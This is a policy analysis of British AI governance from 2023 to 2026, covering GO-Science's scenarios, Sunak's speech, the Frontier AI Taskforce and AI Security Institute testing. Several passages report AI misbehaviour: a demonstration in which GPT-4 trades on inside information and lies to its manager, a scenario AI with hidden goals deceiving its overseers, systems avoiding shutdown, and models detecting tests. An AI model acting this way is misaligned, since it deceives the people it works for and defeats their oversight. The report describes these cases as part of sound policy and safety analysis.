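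Other researchers looked for wider effects and found little. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the American economy was changing only slightly faster than in earlier periods of new technology. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that unemployment had risen more since 2022 among the workers least exposed to AI than among those most exposed. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect from chatbots and could rule out average effects above 1%.

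These results are compatible with the Stanford study. People in their early twenties in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so they could lose a lot of work without much effect on national figures. The Danish study mostly measured what happened to people who already had jobs, so it would not detect a company that had stopped recruiting. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini of Harvard studied about 285,000 American companies and found that after companies adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell compared with other companies, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

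The British evidence is similar but even harder to interpret. Tera Allas and a colleague at the consultancy McKinsey reported in 2025 that online job advertisements had fallen over three years by 38% for the occupations most exposed to AI and by 21% for the least exposed. The government had also raised employers' National Insurance contributions in April 2025, which made young staff more expensive to hire in all kinds of jobs. GO-Science judged in 2026 that hiring had slowed more sharply for entry-level and exposed jobs, but that strong evidence that AI was the cause was still limited.

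By the end of 2025, AI had probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, especially in programming. It had not caused mass unemployment, but the workforce scenario didn't require that by then, since even in 2030 its worst losses are confined to a few sectors. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the employment gap for young workers in the most exposed jobs at 19%, and still found no widespread displacement.

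### How many businesses use AI

Surveys of business use differ so much that they could support almost any of the scenarios. In late 2025, 23% of British businesses told the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that they used some form of AI, up from 9% two years earlier. In McKinsey's international survey that year, 88% of respondents said their organisations used it regularly.

Much of the difference comes from who answered and what the survey counted. The ONS sample includes many small companies, while McKinsey's respondents often work for large ones. McKinsey also counted a company as using AI if only one department did. The wording of the question matters too. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked companies whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about one in ten said yes. When the bureau asked about use in any business function, the share rose to nearly one in five.

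According to the Government Office for Science, about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees at those firms used it. If every firm were the same size, only about one employee in 12 would be using AI provided by their employer. The true share is higher because large firms are more likely to have adopted AI, but these figures are still far from the deep, economy-wide adoption in the knife-edge scenario.

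Financial results were weaker still. Only 39% of McKinsey's respondents reported any effect on their organisation's profits. A widely quoted report from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed in August 2025 that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. That figure is weak evidence, because it came from a fairly small set of interviews, survey answers and public announcements, and many projects had not had long to produce a return. But complaints about poor returns were common, and they are the part of the "AI disappoints" scenario that came closest to happening.

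### Cooperation after Bletchley

At Bletchley, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to work together on the risks of AI. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies agreed to publish the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and ten countries and the European Union backed a network of AI safety institutes.

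The agreement had weakened by the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain said the text was unclear about how the world would govern AI and did not adequately address national security. The US government had by then turned from safety towards growth and competition with China. It continued to restrict exports of advanced chips, though it relaxed some limits during 2025.

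Some cooperation continued. The safety institutes tested models together, and in August 2025 the United Nations agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI. In February 2026 the United States, China and Britain supported a non-binding declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi.

### Which scenario came closest

The scenarios describe 2030, so the fair comparison for now is between their accounts of the mid-2020s and what happened. No company had released anything like their final systems by 2025, but that does not count against them.

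| Uncertainty | The world at the end of 2025 | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Rapid progress; agents could do some software tasks that take people hours, but were still unreliable | Advanced AI on a knife edge |
| Ownership, constraints and access | A few closed American models led, with open-weight models, many of them Chinese, only months behind | AI "Wild West" |
| Safety | Better safeguards that experts could still bypass, more misuse, and models that often recognised tests | AI "Wild West" for misuse; Advanced AI on a knife edge for testing |
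| Level and distribution of use | Very high personal use, shallow business use, and more help for workers than replacement | Unpredictable advanced AI |
| Geopolitical context | Rivalry between the United States and China, and weak common rules | AI disrupts the workforce |

Each of the five uncertainties has a reasonable match, which is a good result for stories written in a few months. The "Wild West" scenario deserves particular credit for including advanced models from authoritarian states, because GO-Science's list of leading companies in the same paper included no Chinese ones. The knife-edge scenario was right about rapid progress, though the progress came mostly from new training methods rather than new model designs. It placed concerns about deceptive test results too late, with evaluators starting to worry about them only around 2030.

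The "AI disappoints" scenario matched events least. It describes investors leaving and models struggling with complex reasoning in the late 2020s, but by 2025 investment was booming and models were solving Olympiad problems. The scenario was still worth including because many well-informed people in 2023 expected progress to stall, and a government that had planned only for rapid progress would have been poorly prepared if it had.

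The scenarios were much less accurate about which developments would occur together. By the end of 2025, AI was progressing rapidly, open models were close behind the leading ones, and international cooperation was poor. In the knife-edge scenario, open-source developers are far behind the leading laboratories. In the "Wild West" scenario they do well, but AI is only moderately capable. "Unpredictable advanced AI" includes powerful open systems, but they appear only in the late 2020s and come from volunteers and people who have left the large companies. In reality, such systems came mostly from well-funded companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

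This matters for a policy that relies on a few companies to block dangerous requests. The policy might work fairly well in the mid-2020s of the knife-edge scenario, because those companies control all the best models. In the "Wild West" scenario it would fail to stop fraud, but the models might be too weak to help with anything much more harmful. In 2025, companies were tightening their safeguards because of what their models could do in biology, and anyone could expect to download a similar model without those safeguards within a year. An official who had tested the policy against the scenarios would have seen dangerous capabilities in one scenario and models outside the companies' control in another, but not both together.

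Two other developments were largely missing from the scenarios. None of the five includes a spending boom large enough to threaten the wider economy, and in two of them shortages of chips or data centres hold developers back. The short versions also omit emotional attachment to chatbots, which appears in the full report only among the "wildcards", ten radical outcomes that GO-Science considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In one of these, "social dilution", people meet their social needs through AI and become less sociable.

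### The new scenarios of June 2026

GO-Science published a replacement set of scenarios in June 2026, this time with AISI and DSIT. The new scenarios start from three possible rates of technical progress up to 2030: progress slows, continues, or accelerates sharply.

AI progress slows in the first two scenarios. In **Slow Burn**, AI writes nearly all software code but struggles with open-ended work, and legal worries and public opposition limit its use. A fall in the value of AI companies in 2028 temporarily slows the economy. In **Open Frontier**, open-weight models almost catch up with closed ones, and Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe. Businesses and attackers both get cheap AI, and operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and avoid shutdown.

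In the next two scenarios, progress continues and AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. **Augmented Growth** is the most hopeful. People stay involved in most work, many new jobs appear, and allied countries agree on safety standards. In **Transformation Economy**, companies replace large numbers of office workers, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Two American companies control the leading models, so most of the profits leave Britain.

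In **Take-Off**, AI speeds up its own development and surpasses experts at nearly all mental work from 2029. The leading AI acquired hidden goals during training. It deceives the people overseeing it and controls critical systems. The United States and China are in an arms race, so officials dismiss warnings.

The Government Office for Science scored these scenarios on six uncertainties, after separating job losses from the level of AI use. In the table, "displacement" means AI replacing workers.

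| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Separating job losses from adoption was a clear improvement over the 2023 scales. The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios both have high adoption and equally capable AI, but they have very different results for workers, which could not be recorded on the 2023 scales.

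### What GO-Science changed and why

Annex C of the 2026 report matches each new scenario with an old one. Slow Burn replaced "AI disappoints" because GO-Science now thought AI was "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Even if models improved more slowly, companies could keep finding new uses for them. GO-Science also lowered the scenario's score for use from 2 to 1, to represent the lowest level it considered plausible for 2030.

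Open Frontier replaced the "Wild West". It paid more attention to the benefits of open models, and its capability score was 1 instead of 3. Transformation Economy replaced "AI disrupts the workforce", and GO-Science raised its adoption score from 3 to 5 because job losses on that scale would require many more firms to adopt AI. Take-Off replaced the knife-edge scenario and absorbed parts of "Unpredictable advanced AI". Its safety score fell from 4 to 1, and its cooperation score from 2 to 1. GO-Science also added a new scenario, Augmented Growth, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. This partly reversed the 2023 decision to leave out favourable futures.

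The explanations are useful but incomplete. Annex C says that Slow Burn's access score rose from 1 to 2, but the score in the scenario itself is 3. Annex C doesn't mention that Transformation Economy scores lower than its predecessor for capability (3 instead of 4) and security (4 instead of 5), or that Take-Off scores higher for access and lower for adoption.

The scores also mean different things in the two reports. In 2023 a capability score of 1 described AI that struggled with complex reasoning. In 2026 it described AI that outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, because GO-Science had defined the lowest score as "substantially more capable" than the systems of the day. "Open Frontier" therefore has far more powerful AI than the "Wild West" did, although its score is two points lower. Most of the change between the two sets of scenarios comes from this higher starting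 point.

The full scenarios report included, as a wildcard, an AI that repeatedly improved itself until it surpassed everyone. It was considered a remote possibility for 2030, useful mainly as a shock to test plans against. Two and a half years later, something very close to it was one of the five main scenarios.

The new scenarios for continued progress are fairly cautious about timing and assume slower progress than the measured trend. They have AI completing tasks that take a person a month or longer in 2029 or 2030. The time horizon for software tasks was about 12 hours in February 2026, and GO-Science cited a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, it would reach a working month of 167 hours in the spring of 2028. GO-Science had good reasons not to rely on this calculation, since METR's time horizon is the task length at which AI succeeds only half the time, and most office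 work is messier than METR's tests.

The new set also includes the two combinations that experts in 2023 had considered most natural. Take-Off has high capability, fairly controlled access, weak safety and low cooperation. Open Frontier has low capability by the new standard, open access and weak safety. GO-Science's own workshops had pointed to these scenarios, but it did not write them until 2026, when it could also learn from real events.

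Merging "Unpredictable advanced AI" into Take-Off had a drawback, because a government would need quite different policies for the two scenarios. In the older one, anybody could download the most dangerous systems, while in Take-Off a partnership between the US government and American companies controls them. GO-Science said the two overlapped, and in both, AI does act in ways its users never intended.

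Some departments may be testing their plans even more narrowly. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the new scenarios but used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It assumed that advanced AI would exist and concentrated on how the health service would use it. This leaves the department without a test of how its plans would fare if an expensive system never became reliable enough to use on patients, though the choice is understandable after three years of rapid progress.

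None of the five 2026 scenarios has the combination that still best describes 2025: AI improving at its recent pace, open models a few months behind, and governments that can't agree on what to do about them. Only Open Frontier scores above 3 for access, and its technical progress slows after 2028. In Augmented Growth, progress continues and open models have partly closed the gap, but security is excellent and the score for cooperation is the highest.

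## Sunak's speech and the Frontier AI Taskforce

GO-Science wrote its scenarios for officials. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, explained the 2023 papers to the public in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. He said the government would respond to the risks by testing the most advanced models, and would put off regulating the companies that made them.

### What Sunak told the public

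Sunak said he would rather have given "the easy speech" about the benefits of AI. He then warned that AI, if handled badly, could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He said terrorists could use it to cause destruction on a greater scale, and criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The last risk he raised was that humanity could "lose control of AI completely" through "super intelligence", which he placed among the "most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but said that people did not need to lose sleep over it "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders still had to act, because the consequences would be so serious and because many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risk.

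Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because the government would always have a presumption in favour of innovation and could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Instead, it would build its own ability to test models, since companies were competing to build the best ones quickly and should not be "marking their own homework".

The CBI (2023), the main business lobby, welcomed the decision not to rush to regulate. It also asked ministers to balance their interest in frontier AI with "immediate effective governance" and help for firms that wanted to use the technology.

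### Where the speech differed from the papers

Sunak began with weapons and terrorism, whereas the UK government's security assessment had ranked digital risks such as fraud and hacking highest to 2025. He also left out its judgement that the need for physical supplies would almost certainly hold back sophisticated attacks. The government's discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), describes the effect of existing systems on biological and chemical risks as "still limited". Sunak's warnings all used "could", so none was false, but a listener would have been more worried about weapons and less worried about fraud than a reader of the papers.

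Sunak also chose a more dramatic word for the most extreme risk than DSIT's "advanced general-purpose AI agents". The UK government used "superintelligence" in its knife-edge scenario, for something that some researchers in the scenario feared. But Sunak made the risk sound less likely than DSIT had. DSIT reported that many experts considered loss of control very unlikely, while many others considered it a real possibility. Sunak mentioned the doubters but presented the other side mainly by citing the extinction statement, which doesn't include a probability.

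DSIT's paper had a section on disruption to the labour market, but Sunak's speech mentioned only the jobs AI would create. When journalists asked about job losses, he said it was too simple to say AI would take people's jobs, though he admitted it would affect the labour market, according to LBC's *Sunak* (2023). The speech also left out DSIT's worry that a few companies might gain too much market power.

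Sunak was wrong to say that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. ARC Evals, an independent group, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, as the Frontier AI Taskforce had reported seven weeks before the speech. DSIT made the more careful claim that there was "little government capacity" for outside checks.

Sunak used the government's limited understanding of AI as a reason to wait before regulating it. The most important omission from his speech was that his own officials had identified a drawback to waiting. The security assessment had described regulation around the world as incomplete, behind current technology and "highly likely failing to anticipate future developments". GO-Science had listed some possible remedies, such as requiring companies to report large training runs and carry out safety assessments.

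### A start-up inside government

The government had announced the Taskforce in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million, according to Computer Weekly. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018, reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* compares the new body to the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Covid-19 vaccines quickly. On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and ministers told Parliament that the new name reflected its role in evaluating risks at the frontier.

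Hogarth published his first progress report the same day. When he arrived in June, DSIT had one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in the field. The total had risen from three to 50 in 11 weeks, and his second report, on 30 October, put it at 150. Recruitment was going well, but the totals did not measure whether the team could test a model properly. Hogarth admitted that the government could not match the companies' pay.

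The Taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both reviewed the discussion paper. It also hired outside groups to help with the tests, and by the end of October it had 11 partners, including ARC Evals, Apollo Research and the security company Trail of Bits. At the summit, the Taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations of misuse, societal harm, loss of control and unpredictable progress. In one, Apollo Research showed GPT-4 playing a trader at an invented firm. The model traded on inside information and then lied about it to its manager.

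In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce expected "a small handful of companies" to finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could bring "another significant jump in capabilities". Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's GPT-4o came out in that period and were better than the original GPT-4, but the clearest jump came in September 2024 with o1. The forecast was reasonable but slightly early, though it can't be scored because the Taskforce wrote only that the models "could" bring such a jump.

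### From Taskforce to Institute

Sunak announced in his speech that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute, and the Taskforce became that institute a week later. Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) that the Institute took over the safety research and testing, while DSIT kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services. Ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In the second progress report, the Institute's mission is to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI.

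The Institute had no legal powers. In a description published by UK Parliament, the government said that it "is not a regulator" and would not decide on regulation. techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body, told its members that the Institute would not certify systems as safe or unsafe, and that developers would still decide what to release.

The team kept growing. In February 2024 it had two dozen researchers, with an average of about seven years' experience each (AI Safety Institute, 2024), and the institute's *Fourth progress report* put the number at more than 30 in May. By 2025 the renamed AI Security Institute had £66 million a year and priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. Its annual budget was large for a government research team, but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI estimated xAI had spent on training Grok 4.

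Most of Sunak's specific promises came true.

| Promise | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| An AI Safety Institute | It opened in November 2023 |
| Tests of new types of AI, for risks from bias to the most extreme | AISI had tested more than 30 systems but no longer focused on bias |
| A first international statement on the risks | 28 countries and the European Union agreed one at Bletchley |
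| A global expert panel and a report on the science | The first full report came out in January 2025 |
| The Institute's work available to the world | AISI published software and many results, but withheld dangerous details |
| Almost £1 billion for a supercomputer | A new government shelved the largest machine in 2024, then promised it up to £750 million in 2025 |

Sunak took the idea for the expert panel from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) was the work of 100 experts, with advisers from 30 countries, the United Nations and the European Union. Unlike the climate panel's summaries, which governments approve line by line, the AI report did not commit any government to its findings. A second edition followed in 2026, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*.

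### Access to the models

The Institute could only test an unreleased model if the developer agreed. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government early or priority access. Official descriptions of this promise varied. In September the Taskforce wrote that the companies had "committed" to deep access. Sunak said on 26 October that they had "already trusted the UK with privileged access". Four days later, the Taskforce said it was working with them "to secure" that access.

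In its third progress report, in February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) announced that it had begun testing models before release, but did not name them. That April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading company to have allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Later that year, AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published the results and warned that they had had limited time for testing.

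Some important models still reached the public before they reached AISI. In August 2025, Time magazine reported that Google had given AISI its Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it to the public in March. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking a safety pledge. There is also no public sign that AISI saw DeepSeek's R1 before its release, though DeepSeek had made no promise to Britain.

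Nobody outside AISI and the companies can list all the untested releases, because AISI has not published a complete list of the more than 30 frontier systems it had studied by the end of 2025. Its results go back to models from 2022, before it existed, so it must have tested some of those systems after their release.

### What two years of testing added

DSIT wrote in 2023 that safety testing was "ad-hoc, with no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices". The department had to rely on academic papers and the companies' own documents for evidence. Two years later the government could measure change itself, by giving successive models the same tasks and comparing their results with those of experts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks skills in biology, hacking and self-replication this way.

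AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. Differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097), so more capable models were not much safer by default. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into its defences, and simple, widely available tricks still worked on some recent systems.

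AISI did not say which companies' models had weak protections. It said it aimed to describe trends, not to compare developers. It may also have wanted to keep the companies' cooperation, though it did not give that as a reason. As a result, a hospital or bank choosing between two models could not use AISI's results to pick the better protected one.

The tests were still immature, and their results depended heavily on the testers' effort and skill. In one cyber experiment, AISI's improved scaffold needed only 13% as much text processing as the ordinary one to reach the same score. A less skilled team could easily have concluded that the same model was less dangerous. AISI was also still checking how reliably AI systems could mark other systems' answers, and some models could detect that they were being tested.

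DSIT's description was accurate in 2023 and partly out of date by the end of 2025. By then, testing had a better scientific basis, and governments, at least in Britain, had far more capacity for it. But there was still no agreed standard for how to test a model or what result should stop its release, and each company set its own limits.

### Two "highly likely" judgements

The security assessment judged it "highly likely" that regulation was failing to anticipate developments. That judgement held up well, scoring 0.0225. The European Union's AI Act is the best test case because it was the most ambitious law of the period. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them later. The final version presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, needed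 only about a third of that. Officials can designate smaller models as systemic risks too, but the law's main criterion missed one of the most important models of 2025.

The other judgement was that governments would "highly likely not have full insight into private sector progress". It also scores 0.0225, but the word "full" made it very easy to get right. In July 2025, for instance, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced Olympiad results from experimental models that the public could not use. British law did not require either company to tell the government that such models existed. AISI's access gave officials a much better view than they had in 2023, but the companies decided how much officials saw.

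### The missing law and the new name

Sunak's government moved some way towards legislation before it lost office. Its February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, made the case for eventually placing "targeted, binding requirements" on developers of highly capable general-purpose models, but did not propose a bill.

Labour had promised binding rules in its manifesto and referred to them in the King's Speech of July 2024. That November Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding. He also planned to make AISI independent of ministers. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. By June Kyle wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which delayed it until the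 next session of Parliament. At the end of 2025 there was no bill, and AISI was still part of DSIT.

On 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI.

This was a clear break with Sunak's promise that the Institute would explore "all the risks", including social harms such as bias and misinformation. The change was smaller in practice than the announcement suggested. AISI went on studying political persuasion, people's emotional reliance on chatbots, and loss of control. The main subject it dropped was discrimination, although DSIT had treated it in 2023 as a significant harm of frontier AI.

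### Whether it was right to wait

The case for Sunak's approach is stronger than his critics thought in 2023. A British law written that winter would probably have used training compute to decide which models to cover, as the European one did, and developers soon found ways to improve models with much less training compute. The tests were also too unreliable for a law to require models to pass them. AISI, which had no power to punish companies, learned a great deal from them, including about safeguards they had good reason to keep private. They might have kept some of this from a regulator.

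Sunak had objected to companies marking their own homework, but his system still left the state dependent on the companies it was checking. A developer could decide whether to submit a model, which version to hand over and how long to allow for tests. It could release the model whatever AISI found, and could stop cooperating if it disliked the results.

Sunak's argument about immature science is a reasonable objection to a law that says how safe a model must be, but a much weaker one to a law that only requires companies to tell the government about a powerful new model and let it run tests. Officials don't need to fully understand a technology before asking to see it, and not understanding it is a good reason to ask. Kyle's plan of November 2024 was close to this second kind of law, and by then AISI had the staff to make use of one.

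Compulsory access would also have had limits. Companies might have released their models later in Britain, and the law could hardly have stopped DeepSeek from publishing weights in China. But it could have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose developer, Google DeepMind, is headquartered in London.
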